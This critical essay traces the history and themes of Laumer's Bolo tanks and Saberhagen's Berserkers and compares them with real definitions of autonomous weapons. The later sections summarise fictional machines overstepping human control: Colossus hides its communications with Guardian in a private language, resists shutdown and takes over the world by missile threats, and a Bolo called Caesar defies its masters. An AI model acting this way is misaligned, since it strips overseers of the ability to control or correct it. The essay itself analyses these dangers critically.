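# Keith Laumer's Bolos and Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers: loyal and hostile war machines in fiction

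## What are the Bolos and the Berserkers, and where did they come from?

The Bolos and the Berserkers are self-directing war machines in American science fiction. The Bolos are giant tanks, which Keith Laumer (1925–1993) introduced in 1960. The later models are self-aware, take pride in their work and serve human commanders out of loyalty. They belong to a military unit called the Dinochrome Brigade. The Berserkers, which Fred Saberhagen (1930–2007) introduced in 1963, are mostly automated warships, able to strip whole planets of life. An extinct species known only as the Builders made them as the ultimate weapon against a rival species. The Berserkers destroyed the rival and then the Builders, and have crossed the galaxy ever since, following their directive to destroy all life.

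Both series started as short stories in the science fiction magazines of the early 1960s, during the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Laumer and Saberhagen had both served in the US Air Force. The magazine *Worlds of Tomorrow* printed a Bolo story in October 1963 and a Berserker story two months later. In both series, the machines are usually left over from an older war. Laumer's first tank wakes after three hundred years of neglect, and Saberhagen's first Berserker is still fighting for masters who died long ago. The series differ in what such a machine does when nobody is left to give it orders.

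### Laumer and his tanks

Laumer served in the Army Air Forces in Europe during the Second World War and took a degree in architecture. He was then an Air Force officer from 1953 to 1956, a diplomat in Burma, and an Air Force officer again from 1960 to 1965. His first story came out in April 1959. He drew on his diplomatic years for his other well-known series, comedies about an interstellar envoy named Retief, and told an interviewer that the Foreign Service had left him plenty of bad memories to use.

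Laumer's Air Force years show in the Bolos, though more in their manner than in their hardware. The machine narrates his *Combat Unit*, which *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* printed in November 1960. It wakes crippled in an enemy laboratory, and almost the first thing it does is ask permission to file a situation report. The prose is clipped, like an officer's report of an action, and full of exact figures, such as the room's length of 40.81 meters and the 0.8 seconds the machine takes to look it over.

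The word "Bolo" does not occur in the story. The narrator calls itself a Mark XXXI Combat Unit, and a posthumous omnibus, Laumer (2002), gives the story's alternative title as "Dinochrome". The name "Bolo" seems to have first appeared the following year in a Retief story, "The Frozen Planet" (September 1961, later retitled "Courier"), where the hero encounters an old "Bolo Resartus" and disables it by tampering with its controls. "The Night of the Trolls" followed in 1963, "The Last Command" in the January 1967 issue of *Analog* and "A Relic of War" in 1969. In 1976 the publisher Berkley collected them all as *Bolo: The Annals of the Dinochrome Brigade*, with a new story, "Field Test", and a mock-historical essay.

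Laumer told the saga more or less backwards. *Bolos*, an online essay on the series, observes that he created the finished machine first and then set nearly every story after the tanks' great days, when they lie buried under rubble or stand in a town as a mascot. The essay suggests he did this because by 1960 the tank was insignificant next to an intercontinental missile with a nuclear warhead, and a man who had been young in the Second World War might well look back on it with affection. The timing fits this explanation, since the first American submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles left on patrol in the same month "Combat Unit" appeared.

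In an interview with Grayshaw (2024), William H. Keith, who later wrote Bolo novels, discusses "The Last Command", in which an aged commander climbs onto the radioactive hulk of his old tank and talks to it. Keith remarks that nobody could do that with a guided missile cruiser or a B-52 bomber. His remark suggests that the tank suited Laumer because it was the last big weapon a soldier could know personally.

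That reading is plausible, but it comes from an admirer. Laumer seems to have left no account of where the Bolos came from or what he meant by them, so any claim about his purpose has to rest on the stories. SF Encyclopedia's *Laumer, Keith* identifies him chiefly with wish-fulfilment novels about supermen. "Combat Unit" fits that pattern as well as it fits nostalgia, because its stripped and humiliated hero regains his powers one circuit at a time.

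A stroke in 1971 stopped Laumer from writing for some years, and critics generally rate his later work below his earlier work. He returned to the tanks with the novel *Rogue Bolo* in 1986, and in 1990 Baen Books collected it and most of the older stories in *The Compleat Bolo*. The cover copy promoted the book with the question "can you trust those who are your servants not to turn on you?" After Laumer died in 1993, Baen continued the series with new Bolo stories by other writers, with copyrights starting that year, and later with David Weber's collection *Bolo!*. Keith told Grayshaw that he hadn't planned to write about Bolos until Bill Fawcett, a literary packager, offered him a book.

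The later writers also made the tanks bigger. Publishers Weekly's review of Keith's novel *Bolo Strike* gives the weight of a Mark XXXIII as 32,000 tons. Much of what fans now know as Bolo lore is therefore not Laumer's, and a reader who wants his view of the machine needs the stories from 1960 to 1990.

### From crewed tank to thinking tank

"A Short History of the Bolo Fighting Machines", the essay in the 1976 collection, describes the Bolos' development, which the stories had skipped. It is about five pages long and imitates a technical history. Its first sentence, which LibraryThing reproduces, traces the armored vehicle to the war wagons of John Huss in fifteenth-century Bohemia. (The real wagons belonged to Huss's followers, who fought after his death.) The essay then continues into the future in the same tone.

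The Bolo Division of General Motors builds the first Bolo near the end of the twentieth century. This Mark I is a large but conventional tank of about 150 tonnes, with powered mechanisms that let a smaller crew run it. The Mark III weighs twice as much, carries batteries that last up to ten years of fighting, and can act alone within narrow limits. The Mark XV Model M, which follows several centuries of improvement, is the first Bolo designed to operate normally with nobody on board. The passage that SF Gateway reprints puts it in the twenty-fifth century and has it serving on remote worlds for more than two hundred years.

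Laumer's generals next ask for a tank that can think, because they fear that an enemy will capture a Bolo and use it, not because they want a cleverer tank. A fully automated tank works for whoever holds the controls, as Retief exploits in "Courier". The solution is the Mark XX Model B, which directs itself and is, "quite incidentally", self-aware. It can tell its own side from someone who has stolen it. The narrator of "Combat Unit", for example, refuses an order because the voice is not its commander's.

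The High Command greets the Mark XX with little enthusiasm because a tank without an operator might run amok. The generals now worry less about who gives the machine its orders and much more about the machine itself. Laumer worked this out late, in a history he wrote sixteen years after "Combat Unit", where the tank is loyal and nobody explains how it became loyal.

### Saberhagen and the checkers game

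There are many accounts of the Berserker's origin. Saberhagen grew up in Chicago, served in the Air Force from 1951 to 1955, and worked as an electronics technician at Motorola from 1958 to 1962, according to The Independent's *Fred Saberhagen* (2007), an obituary by the critic John Clute. He wrote in his spare time and sold his first story for publication in 1961.

Saberhagen (1977), in *The Berserker Story*, dates the invention of the Berserkers to the early summer of 1962. He was writing a story about a computer that could play a simplified form of checkers and was made of only a game board, a few small boxes and some colored beads. Donald Michie, a British researcher, had built a similar device for noughts and crosses in 1961 from about three hundred matchboxes. Each box stood for a position on the board, and each bead inside it for a possible move. On the machine's turn, Michie found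 the right box, drew a bead at random and made the move that matched its color. He removed the beads that had led to a loss and added more after a win, and over many games the machine came to play well, though nothing in it understood the game. Saberhagen does not mention Michie, but the computer in his story also uses boxes and colored beads.

Saberhagen had set the story in space without thinking about it, and was well into the writing when he noticed that he had no villain for the hero to destroy on the second-to-last page. So he typed a new opening paragraph about "a vast fortress, containing no life", which its dead masters had set to destroy anything that lived, and which men called a berserker. By his own account, he gave the matter no more conscious thought than that.

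Frederik Pohl, who edited the magazine *If*, bought the story but preferred the berserker ship to the rest of it, writing in his acceptance note that the ship "seems to promise much more color and drama than the checker game provides". He changed Saberhagen's title, "To Move and Win", to "Fortress Ship" and published the story in January 1963. Saberhagen never liked the new title and had the story renamed "Without a Thought" for the 1967 collection *Berserker*. The first printing earned him $50. Pohl then pressed him for more berserker stories, arguing that a connected series would make a writer's name faster than the same number of separate stories, and Saberhagen conceded that Pohl had been right.

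Saberhagen (1980) gives the same account in *The Berserker Series* and adds that the machine felt "not so much an invention as a recognition". This second account adds less support than it seems to, because it refers to 1977 as the current year. Both accounts therefore date from the same time, fifteen years after the event, when Saberhagen had already told the story often. Still, the detail about the checkers game fits the published story, whose plot does depend on a game, and Pohl's note supports it.

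Neither essay mentions the Cold War, but Clute connects the Berserker to it. He thinks the Berserker was perfectly designed to resonate with the fears of the time, and that it let readers externalize their dread and guilt about what their own leaders seemed ready to do. (He writes of 1961, a year earlier than Saberhagen's own date.) In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn had imagined a "Doomsday Machine", a computer wired to destroy all human life if enough bombs fell on the United States, and the Cuban missile crisis came between the writing of "Fortress Ship" and its issue date. Nothing shows that Saberhagen had read Kahn. But an idea that comes "out of the bottom of my subconscious", as he put it, can draw heavily on the newspapers, so his account and Clute's do not really conflict.

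The series then ran for over forty years. The second story, "Goodlife" (December 1963), takes its title from the Berserkers' word for living beings who help them kill other life. SF Encyclopedia's *Saberhagen, Fred* lists the novels and collections from *Berserker* in 1967 to *Rogue Berserker* in 2005, and describes the first several as the strongest. Other writers contributed to this series too, but under Saberhagen's supervision. For *Berserker Base* (1985), he wrote passages linking stories by Poul Anderson, Larry Niven, Connie Willis and others.

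Saberhagen had a practical explanation for the series' long life. He wrote that some series converge because each choice the author makes about the characters narrows the next. The Berserker stories could go on indefinitely because the machines repair themselves in hidden bases, improve their own designs and build more of their kind. These abilities also make them frightening weapons. When Pohl read "Stone Place" (1965), he worried that its great battle had wiped them out, but Saberhagen had been too canny for that, and the Berserkers came back "as briskly as dandelions".

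### Earlier killer machines

Saberhagen wrote that when he began, he knew of no other story about automatic war machines that nobody could turn off, but he later came to believe that Theodore Sturgeon had written one in 1948, "There Is No Defense". SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* also lists that story as a precursor. Sturgeon's "Invader", like a Berserker, is a ship left over from a long-past interstellar war, with a program to wipe out organic life. The same entry lists a second precursor from 1948, the "Mad Mind" in Arthur C. Clarke's "Against the Fall of Night", though it is less similar because it has no body and seems to hate matter itself as well as life.

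In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), the killers are small robots called claws, which the United Nations side releases in a war against Russia. The claws build and improve themselves underground, and they attack any human who is not wearing a special wristband, the only protection their makers have. Those makers are soldiers in the reader's near future rather than a vanished alien species.

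So the basic idea was at least fifteen years old when "Fortress Ship" appeared. Saberhagen added a name and a long run of stories, enough for SF Encyclopedia to treat "berserker" as a general term for machines of this type and to trace descendants in the work of Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and Alastair Reynolds.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have not agreed on terms for machines that fight without an operator. The United States Department of Defense, in the January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override, and it does not require the machine to have a mind. Laumer's crewed Mark I does not meet it, but the Mark III that guards a spaceship in "The Night of the Trolls" does, even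 though it is not self-aware.

The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition, but emphasizes that the person who switches the weapon on does not choose, or even know, the particular target. This definition is broad enough to cover some air-defense systems that have been in service for decades, and arguably land mines, which the American directive explicitly excludes.

Other states have defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. British military doctrine of 2017 kept the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent. A late-model Bolo would pass that test, but hardly any real weapon of the day could. A Chinese paper for the 2018 United Nations talks in Geneva described the weapons at issue as lethal, free of human control for the whole of their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed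 human expectations. This very nearly describes a Berserker, and it would exclude a Bolo that still answers to its commander. The American definition is more useful for comparing the two because it covers both machines and depends only on what they do.

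## Why does one machine protect people and the other kill them?

In the two founding stories, "Combat Unit" and "Fortress Ship", each machine pursues a purpose that somebody built into it, and neither shows any concern for strangers, despite the Bolo's reputation as a protector. The Bolo's purpose ties it to a commander who can tell it to stop, while the Berserker's purpose is to end all life, and it needs nobody's approval to continue.

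### What the Bolo is loyal to

At the start of "Combat Unit", the tank drives into a sealed, armored room that looks like a trap to it, because "the order has been given". Later, as it searches what remains of its memory, it finds that the order came through a part of its command center that someone had tampered with. It concludes that the order was "not from my Command Unit, not a legal command". When a voice from a loudspeaker then tells it to stay still, the tank ignores the voice and sends heat down the speaker's cable until the creature at the microphone yells, which the tank calls "a moment of triumph".

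The tank then learns what was done to it by overhearing two of the enemy argue. They had stripped the captured Bolos of their guns and used them as wrecking machines. One of the two had also cut out this tank's memory and most of its basic circuits, expecting "a docile slave". But its personality center survived, which the tank opens to learn about itself. It finds light, sound and shapes first, then the commander's voice, and with it "Loyalty. Obedience. Comradeship". After those come pride in having a function and a fear of oblivion. It finds nothing about mercy or human beings in general. Loyalty is almost as basic to it as sight, and presumably the designers installed both.

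The tank is loyal, but it doesn't follow every rule. In a battle it remembers, it asks permission to leave its assigned mission and attack a missile battery. Once the fire gets heavier, it shoots without asking, because "the Commander will understand". It ends the battle with its treads gone, sitting on the launching tube so that no missile can leave.

The tank reasons the same way after its escape. The enemy drops an electrified mesh on it, but the mesh recharges the tank, which uses the power to blow up their reactor. It finds fourteen of the Brigade's twenty tanks on a ruined ramp and wakes all but one. They cannot reach their commander, so it takes command itself. It calls this "an unprecedented step" and is sure he would see the need.

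The tank first decides to attack. It detects an enemy "population concentration" 23.45 kilometers away, leads the others there, surrounds the dome and breaks it open. Nobody resists. The tank wants the power station to send a distress signal, and it describes the breach in a single sentence. Laumer doesn't say what happened to the people inside.

An answer arrives almost three hours later. The tank's program tells it to accept a recorded identification code as proof that the speaker is its new commander, so it does. It learns that the other Brigades are gone and that both sides have sunk to roughly pre-atomic technology and been deadlocked for over two centuries. Its orders are to hold its position against "all assault or negotiation whatsoever". The tank calculates that relief is 47.128 years away. The story ends as the wait begins, with the tank playing Bizet and looking forward to thinking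 about time, entropy and death.

In his *Introduction* to a later collection of Bolo stories, the novelist David Weber says the Bolos surpass their creators in honor, devotion and duty, and he emphasizes how often they die for people who have betrayed them. This description fits other Bolo stories better than it fits the first, "Combat Unit". The tank in that story shows plenty of honor and devotion, but toward its commander and comrades. It protects no civilians, and the only settlement it comes across belongs to the enemy.

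### What the Berserker is told to do

In Saberhagen's "Without a Thought" (1963, first published as "Fortress Ship"), the Berserker has a "basic command" from its ancient warlords to destroy every living thing it meets. The command doesn't specify a method, so the machine can attack, wait, withdraw or talk. It speaks the language of Earth's spacemen in a cracked voice pieced together from recordings of its prisoners.

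The warlords built the berserker as "a random factor" to release in enemy territory, where it would do whatever damage it could. People in the story believe that it chooses its plan of battle by the decay of atoms in a radioactive block deep inside it. Nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay, so no opponent could work out the machine's next move, even in theory. But some of its moves are bad. Early in the story it has a pilot at its mercy and fails to attack, perhaps because he has fooled it or because it is avoiding the obvious move. Saberhagen calls it "half genius, half idiot". Chance affects only its tactics, though, and it never stops trying to kill.

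Del Murray pilots a one-man fighter, with a larger ship on the far side of the Berserker. The two ships need a third before they can attack, and it is still hours away. The Berserker has a mind weapon, a beam that stops any brain, human or electronic, from planning or predicting. It works for about two hours at a time, and the victim does not notice that anything is wrong. Del therefore has himself tied to his chair and hands the controls to his pet, Newton, an alien animal like a large dog with an ape's forelegs. Newton cannot plan anyway, but he can repeat a sequence he has learned.

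The Berserker then proposes a simplified game of checkers, to be played by radio, and promises not to kill Del "right away" if he plays well enough. The commander of the larger ship sees at once that the machine will use the game to monitor Del's mind while it turns up the beam, and will attack as soon as it is certain that his mind has gone. Newton has to play badly at first and then improve with practice, as a person would, so a list of perfect moves would not help.

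*Fred Saberhagen's Berserker*, a review on the blog Skulls in the Stars, calls this basically a story about a Turing test, in which a judge has to decide from the answers alone whether they come from a person or a machine. Here the judge is a machine, and it will kill the player if he fails.

### How the boxes learn

Del's solution is a couple of hundred small boxes. Each lid shows one position in the game, with a colored arrow for each move open to Newton, and each box starts with six beads of each color. Newton finds the box that matches the board, draws a bead without looking and makes the move marked by the arrow of that color. He keeps the bead out until the game is over. If he has lost, he throws away every bead he drew in that game.

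Suppose a box offers three moves and one of them is bad. At first Newton has a 6 in 18 chance of choosing it. Each time he loses a game with it and throws away the bead, the chance falls, first to 5 in 17, then to 4 in 16, and eventually to 1 in 13. Once the sixth bead is gone, he can never make that move again.

The rule also removes beads for good moves. If Newton plays well on his second turn and blunders on his fourth, he throws away both beads. The chance of a bad move in the second-turn box then rises slightly, from 6 in 18 to 6 in 17. The method still works because bad moves lead to defeat more often than good ones, so their beads are removed faster. The boxes for the end of the game improve first. Once Newton stops blundering there, he no longer loses beads for good early moves.

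Saberhagen rushes the process. Even if only the bad move ever loses, Newton needs an average of three tries to pick the first of its beads, 3.4 to pick the second and thirteen to pick the last. That adds up to about 35 visits to a single box, in a match that lasts little more than two hours. But Newton can survive without playing perfectly as long as he appears to be learning, and after several defeats he starts to get draws. The third ship then arrives, and the humans destroy the Berserker while Newton is still using the boxes to hold it to a draw.

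The idea is probably linked to Donald Michie's matchbox machine, though Del, who lives in the future, says only that it is "a couple of centuries old". Martin Gardner described Michie's machine in his *Scientific American* column in March 1962, a few months before Saberhagen started his story. Gardner also proposed a smaller machine that learned only by losing beads. Del's system never gains beads either, whereas Michie's does, so the column is a more likely source than Michie's own work, though no statement by Saberhagen confirms it.

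### People as tools

The second story, "Goodlife", introduces a human on the Berserker's side, which "Fortress Ship" does not have. According to the summary in Dark Worlds Quarterly, the Berserker has kept a man alive since he was a small child and has taught him to hate humans. (According to a reader's review on Goodreads, he was born inside the machine.) When the Berserker captures a man and a woman, he is drawn to them, while the male captive, Hemphill, works out how to blow the machine up.

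Sparing this man for a time is consistent with the Berserker's directive, because his help may let it take many more lives. Berserkers use other prisoners in worse ways. A young captive in a later story has heard of them wiring human brains into their computers and keeping people as targets for testing new weapons.

Saberhagen's *Some Events At the Templar Radiant* (1979) shows how such a bargain starts. A scientist named Sabel wires up the remains of a wrecked Berserker in his laboratory and orders it to answer his questions. It replies that it is "not constrained" to answer, but offers to trade information for "lives to be destroyed". Sabel fetches a laboratory animal, but the Berserker notices that it isn't human and refuses to trade. The Berserker can bargain and evidently values some killings above others, but it never considers not killing.

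Both machines refuse orders from a stranger. The Bolo would obey the right person, but Sabel knows of nobody the Berserker would obey. He suspects that the Builders had some safe way to approach their machines for testing, and he sets his own computers to look for it.

### Can the Berserkers reproduce, and do they have minds?

The Berserkers did not multiply at first. In "Fortress Ship", the machine and "many others like it" are left over from an old war, and Saberhagen says nothing about new ones. The description of *Berserkers: The Beginning* (1998), which seems to quote "Goodlife", mentions repair machines closing a wound two miles wide, but this doesn't show that the Berserkers could build more of themselves.

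In *Stone Place* (1965), the humans count the Berserkers as if their number were limited. About three hundred appear. The humans destroy ninety, another 176 are captured or wreck themselves, and thirty or more escape. A witness concludes that their power as a fleet "has been broken", which helps explain why Pohl thought the series might be over. By 1977 Saberhagen was writing that the stories had already established "new construction" in hidden bases. The change therefore came between 1963 and 1977, and it turned the Berserkers from relics that humans might wear down into a threat that could continue indefinitely.

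It is harder to settle whether the Berserkers are conscious, because Saberhagen's wording varies even within the first story. He calls the machine's war against life "unconscious", but a little later says that it is "in some electrical way conscious" of its own damage. In *Stone Place* he denies a mind to the machines on both sides, writing that the human fleet's computers and the Berserkers' computers fight each other, "neither caring, neither knowing". But the narrator of *Berserker* (Saberhagen, 1967) claims contact with "the minds of men and of machines".

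The firmest claims that Berserkers have minds come from the sales copy on Saberhagen's website, which calls the computers in *Berserker* "self-aware" and the machines in *Berserker Man* (Saberhagen, 1979) "sentient doomsday devices". That copy was written to sell books, so the stories should count for more. In the stories, a Berserker monitors its own condition, guesses at what its opponents are thinking and plans accordingly, and "self-aware" may mean no more than that. Nothing in the early stories suggests that a Berserker enjoys killing or hates its victims, and Newton's boxes are a reason not to assume that anything that learns must have a mind.

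The Bolo reports pride, impatience, and grief for the one comrade that does not wake. Readers believe it has these feelings because it describes them.

### Who tells the story

Laumer has the tank narrate in the present tense. The reader knows only what the tank knows, so its escape feels like a prisoner's escape. The tank's sympathies also shape what it mentions. It praises a mechanical arm that it has just torn apart as "a brave opponent, but clumsy", and says nothing about anyone in the dome.

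"Fortress Ship" keeps the reader outside the Berserker's mind. People on the two ships guess at what it is doing, and the story qualifies much of what it says about the machine's reasoning with "perhaps" or "men thought". The narrator Saberhagen added in 1967 can read minds, but promises to share the secret thoughts of "your heroes and your traitors", who are all human.

Roger Zelazny focused more closely on the machine in "Itself Surprised", his contribution to *Berserker Base*. The opening, quoted on the blog Where There Had Been Darkness (2011), follows a Berserker on its way to destroy a planet and explains why it needs no tricks and no help from "fallible goodlife". Even here, Zelazny describes the machine's purpose and abilities but gives it no feelings.

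Much of the moral difference comes from the choice of narrator. Told by the people inside the dome, the events of "Combat Unit" could pass for a Berserker story. A war machine left over from a conflict three centuries earlier wakes in a laboratory, blows up the reactor, gathers others of its kind and smashes its way into a town that does not fight back. An enemy general even sounds like a Saberhagen character when he says that the old hulks "contain carnage and death" and are the work of an alien science his people never mastered.

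### Are both machines simply obedient?

One possible explanation is that both machines obey but have different orders. This easily fits the Berserkers. According to Skulls in the Stars, the doomsday weapons "followed their programming to the letter". They did not rebel, and their program may have required them to destroy the Builders.

The Bolo is a less clear case of obedience. It fires without permission in the battle it remembers, later takes command of the Brigade without authority, and has no commander at all for most of the story. But each time it breaks a rule, it decides to do so by asking what its commander would want, and it gives up its independence as soon as a voice gives the right code over the radio. It is still obeying, but it obeys a person's wishes rather than a fixed instruction.

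Weber points out that Laumer reused the awakening scene in the novel *A Plague of Demons* (1964). In that book, aliens put stolen human brains into their fighting machines, and the brains wake up and turn on the aliens. The hardware is much like a Bolo's, but no one built loyalty to the aliens into these minds. Waking up does not make a war machine loyal, so the Bolo's goodwill depends on what its designers put in its personality center.

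A living commander makes the other difference by limiting what the tank does. The new commander doesn't make it kinder, and even forbids it to negotiate. The tank had chosen its own target and broken open a settlement before his message arrived, but afterward it stays where it is and listens to music. Laumer does not say what it would have done if nobody had answered, with at least a dozen other tanks behind it and the enemy still on the planet.

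Obedience therefore explains much of how the two machines behave, but it does not make the Bolo safe. A commander could presumably also have ordered the tank to kill everything on the planet, and nothing it finds in its personality center would have made it refuse.

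## How can a machine built to protect people become a danger to them?

Most of the dangerous machines in these stories are still doing the job their designers gave them. Some mistake friends for enemies, and some end up obeying the wrong master. Others have a directive without limits, or carry out a sensible one in a way their makers never wanted. Usually the machine is stopped only because a particular person happens to be alive and nearby, and in several stories nothing stops it.

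### Taking friends for enemies

"The Last Command" takes place on the planet New Devon, seventy years after a war. An engineer named Pete Reynolds is blasting rock for a new spaceport, directly above a damaged and radioactive Bolo that the military buried there. The blogger mporcius notes in *Three 1960s Bolo stories by Keith Laumer* (2019) that the local government never checked its records, so nobody warned Reynolds. The explosions wake the Bolo under 200 meters of rock. It believes the war is still going on, digs itself out and heads for a city a few kilometers away, which it mistakes for an enemy fortress.

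The Bolo has no ammunition left and crawls at about two miles per hour. But it is forty-five feet high, it wrecks a highway overpass, and nothing the planet's defense force fires at it gets through its armor. Only its former commander, now ninety, has a chance of stopping it, if he can get close enough for it to recognize him. According to *Bolos*, he knows the radiation will kill him and doesn't care, because he gets to ride a Bolo one last time. He stops it, and the city survives.

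Brown (2016), in *Who Guards the Guards?*, considers this perhaps the best Bolo story and reads it as both a warning about giving machines power over life and death and a tribute to courage. According to *The Last Command by Keith Laumer* (2022), the editors of the anthology *The World Turned Upside Down* emphasized the veteran and his sense of duty, but the reviewer read the story very differently. The ending is a moving tribute to a veteran, but it is alarming as a safety arrangement because New Devon has no code, switch or weapon that can stop the Bolo. If the old man had died a year earlier, the same loyalty that made the Bolo stop for him would have sent it on into the city.

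A later Bolo makes a similar mistake on a smaller scale. The cover copy of Weber's *Bolo!* describes a brain-damaged tank "protecting" two children from an enemy that doesn't exist. Another Bolo has to hunt it down and rescue the children.

The claws in Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) find people by their body heat and do not distinguish friend from enemy. United Nations soldiers wear wristbands that give off radiation, which shuts down any claw nearby. If a soldier loses his band, the claws will attack him whatever uniform he has on. People keep away from the underground factories because they are too dangerous, and eventually the factories start to make new types of claw with a lead lining that makes the bands useless.

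The new types also look human. One is a wounded soldier on a crutch. Another is a small boy with a teddy bear, who asks a passing soldier to take him along and, once inside the bunker, lets in hundreds more like him. Now the people cannot tell friend from enemy. Hendricks, an American major, walks for hours beside one of the boys and offers him bread and mutton. Later a soldier called Klaus shoots his comrade Rudi, insisting that Rudi is a robot of the one type nobody has identified. Rudi's body has human bones, and Klaus himself turns out to be a robot.

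Hendricks gives a young woman named Tasso the last escape rocket and the signal that will guide it to the UN base on the Moon. Then he sees several more Tassos coming toward him across the ash. Nobody in the story stops the claws. His only comfort is that one type has built a bomb to use against the others, so they may destroy each other.

### Falling into the wrong hands

In *The Night of the Trolls* (Laumer, 1963), an astronaut named Jackson wakes from suspended animation decades late in a ruined American research base. He has no electronic pass, so a driverless Bolo on sentry duty treats him as an intruder. (The 1963 magazine text calls this tank a Mark II, though accounts of the story number its two Bolos differently.) The magazine's blurb says the machine "had forgotten it had friends". The sentry is also easily fooled. Jackson turns up the insulation in his suit to hide his body heat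 and sets fire to a scrap of paper, and the Bolo shoots the paper.

The greater danger comes from Mallon, an old colleague of Jackson's who woke up twenty years before him. Mallon is now a warlord who calls himself the Baron and wants to conquer the East Coast. He has his own Bolo outside his palace, but he needs Jackson to get it working properly and to deal with the sentry. Neither tank can think, so anyone who gains control of one can use it. Mallon forces Jackson to repair his tank, but Jackson escapes, takes over the sentry and uses it to lure Mallon's tank into an empty missile silo. By the end of the story, Jackson rules the area and plans to rebuild a decent civilization. A better man now controls the Bolos, but only because Jackson knew more about them than Mallon did.

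A thinking Bolo should avoid this problem, since a thief cannot simply take its controls. In William H. Keith's novel *Bolo Rising* (1998), however, hostile machines called the !*!*! take over the mind of a Mark XXXIII Bolo named Hector and make it guard human prisoners. According to TV Tropes, a wiki written by fans, the !*!*! descend from machines that rebelled against their masters, and they roam the galaxy killing without end, which makes them very like Berserkers.

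Hector eventually fights the !*!*! under a new human commander. His previous commander, whose brain the !*!*! have kept alive and wired into one of their fortresses, passes Hector vital information. Human help again decides the outcome, even though Hector is the most advanced standard model of Bolo.

In *The Road to Damascus*, by John Ringo and Linda Evans, a lawful but corrupt government uses its Bolo against civilian protesters and awards it a medal each time. A test for impostors would not have protected the protesters, because the orders were genuine. The Bolo obeys many times before its conscience stops it. According to TV Tropes, it then rebels, starting by shooting the medals off its own hull.

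### A directive without limits

The Berserkers killed their makers, the Builders, very soon after wiping out the rival species, the Red Race, when humans were still making stone tools. Nobody had stolen the machines, and they had not confused one side with the other, so the Builders had made a different kind of mistake.

The series leaves two explanations open. The Builders may never have exempted themselves from the directive, in which case the machines followed it exactly, or they may have had some protection and lost it when a malfunction changed the programming. The characters have little evidence because the Berserkers left only a few video and voice recordings of their makers, though the novel *Berserker Kill* (1993) reveals a handful of Builders in suspended animation.

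The first explanation fits the early stories better. The basic command has no exceptions, and the Builders meant to use the machines in enemy territory, so they may have relied on distance to keep themselves safe. A malfunction would have had to affect the whole fleet or spread through it. That is possible if the machines shared a design or copied one another's programs, but it requires more bad luck than a badly written order does. In either case, the Builders had no way to call the machines back once they turned around.

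### Keeping the peace by threat

The British writer D. F. Jones imagined a computer with orders to prevent nuclear war in his novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). The American government gives Colossus complete control of the country's missiles, reasoning that a computer will not lose its temper or panic and will certainly retaliate if anyone attacks. Colossus's designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain where nobody can tamper with it or switch it off.

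Building Colossus without an off switch makes sense because an enemy could try to frighten, deceive or bribe a president into using one, which would weaken the deterrent. But it also means that the Americans cannot turn Colossus off themselves.

In the film, Colossus takes control in stages:

1. Soon after the Americans switch it on, Colossus announces that there is another system like it. This is Guardian, which the Soviet Union has built in secret for the same purpose.
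2. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, and the two governments agree. The machines begin with simple arithmetic, soon pass beyond any mathematics that people know, and work out a language that only they can read.
3. The two governments take fright, partly over their military secrets, and cut the link. The machines demand it back. When the leaders refuse, each machine launches a missile at the other's country.
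4. The leaders restore the link. Colossus then shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other one destroys a Soviet oil complex and the town beside it.
5. The machines now act as one. They have Guardian's chief designer killed and put Forbin under constant surveillance.
6. The Americans and Soviets secretly try to disable the warheads during routine servicing. Colossus finds out, blows up two missiles in their silos and announces that it controls the world.

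Colossus needs no soldiers, because people carry out its orders, including executions, once it has shown that it will fire its missiles. It can also fairly claim to have done its job. "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," it tells the world. "This object is attained." It also promises to end famine and disease. Its designers had wanted to keep their freedom too, but they had only asked for peace. Nobody stops Colossus in the first novel or the film, and in Jones's sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), people need help from Mars to do it.

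Laumer's *Rogue Bolo* (1986) takes a much more optimistic view of a disobedient machine. The novel is a broad satire of an empire that rules a future Earth, told through letters, notes and transcripts. A huge new Bolo nicknamed Caesar detects an alien threat, decides it can't trust its human masters and deals with the aliens in its own way. Brown finds Caesar nearly omnipotent and far cleverer than anyone giving it orders, and says the humans are lucky that it stays loyal to their better interests.

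Caesar and Colossus both decide that they know better than the government, and both have the power to act on that belief. Laumer's reader can side with Caesar because the aliens are real and the officials are fools. In the first days of either rebellion, though, officials would see much the same thing, a powerful machine that had stopped taking orders for reasons they could not check. They cannot stop Caesar any more than Forbin can stop Colossus, so they are safe only because Caesar means well.

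### Safeguards that make things worse

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people. Brown points out that such laws would make no sense in a weapon, and that Laumer gave his tanks military virtues instead. The designers in David Weber's novella "Miles to Go" (1995) did not think these virtues were enough, so they added two safeguards, both of which go wrong.

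The early self-aware Bolos had rather bloodthirsty personalities that frightened their designers. As a first safeguard, the designers divided each tank's mind into separate systems that joined up fully only in battle. At any other time, the Bolo had "the initiative of a rock" and depended on people to tell it what to do.

This meant that fighting was the only thing a Bolo could do on its own. As the tank aged, a failing part or a corrupted file might switch on its independence by accident, and it would then wake up ready for battle with no enemy in sight. The restraint therefore made an old Bolo more likely to go rogue. The early models also had trouble telling an unauthorized visitor from a hostile one, so a farmer looking for scrap metal could set one off. The Dinochrome Brigade decided that refitting them would cost too much, and spent decades finding abandoned tanks and burning out their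 command centers. The soldiers hated this work, which felt to them like murder. (Laumer had already used the idea in "Final Mission", published with *Rogue Bolo*, where a general has lost his position for refusing to do something similar.)

Every self-aware Bolo carries the second safeguard, the Total Systems Override Program, which soldiers call the Omega Worm. It erases any Bolo that disobeys a direct order from its properly identified commander. But Captain Paul Merrit, the hero of the novella, says in a later chapter from Baen that no undamaged Bolo in good repair has ever violated orders, and that the accidents have all involved damage or neglect.

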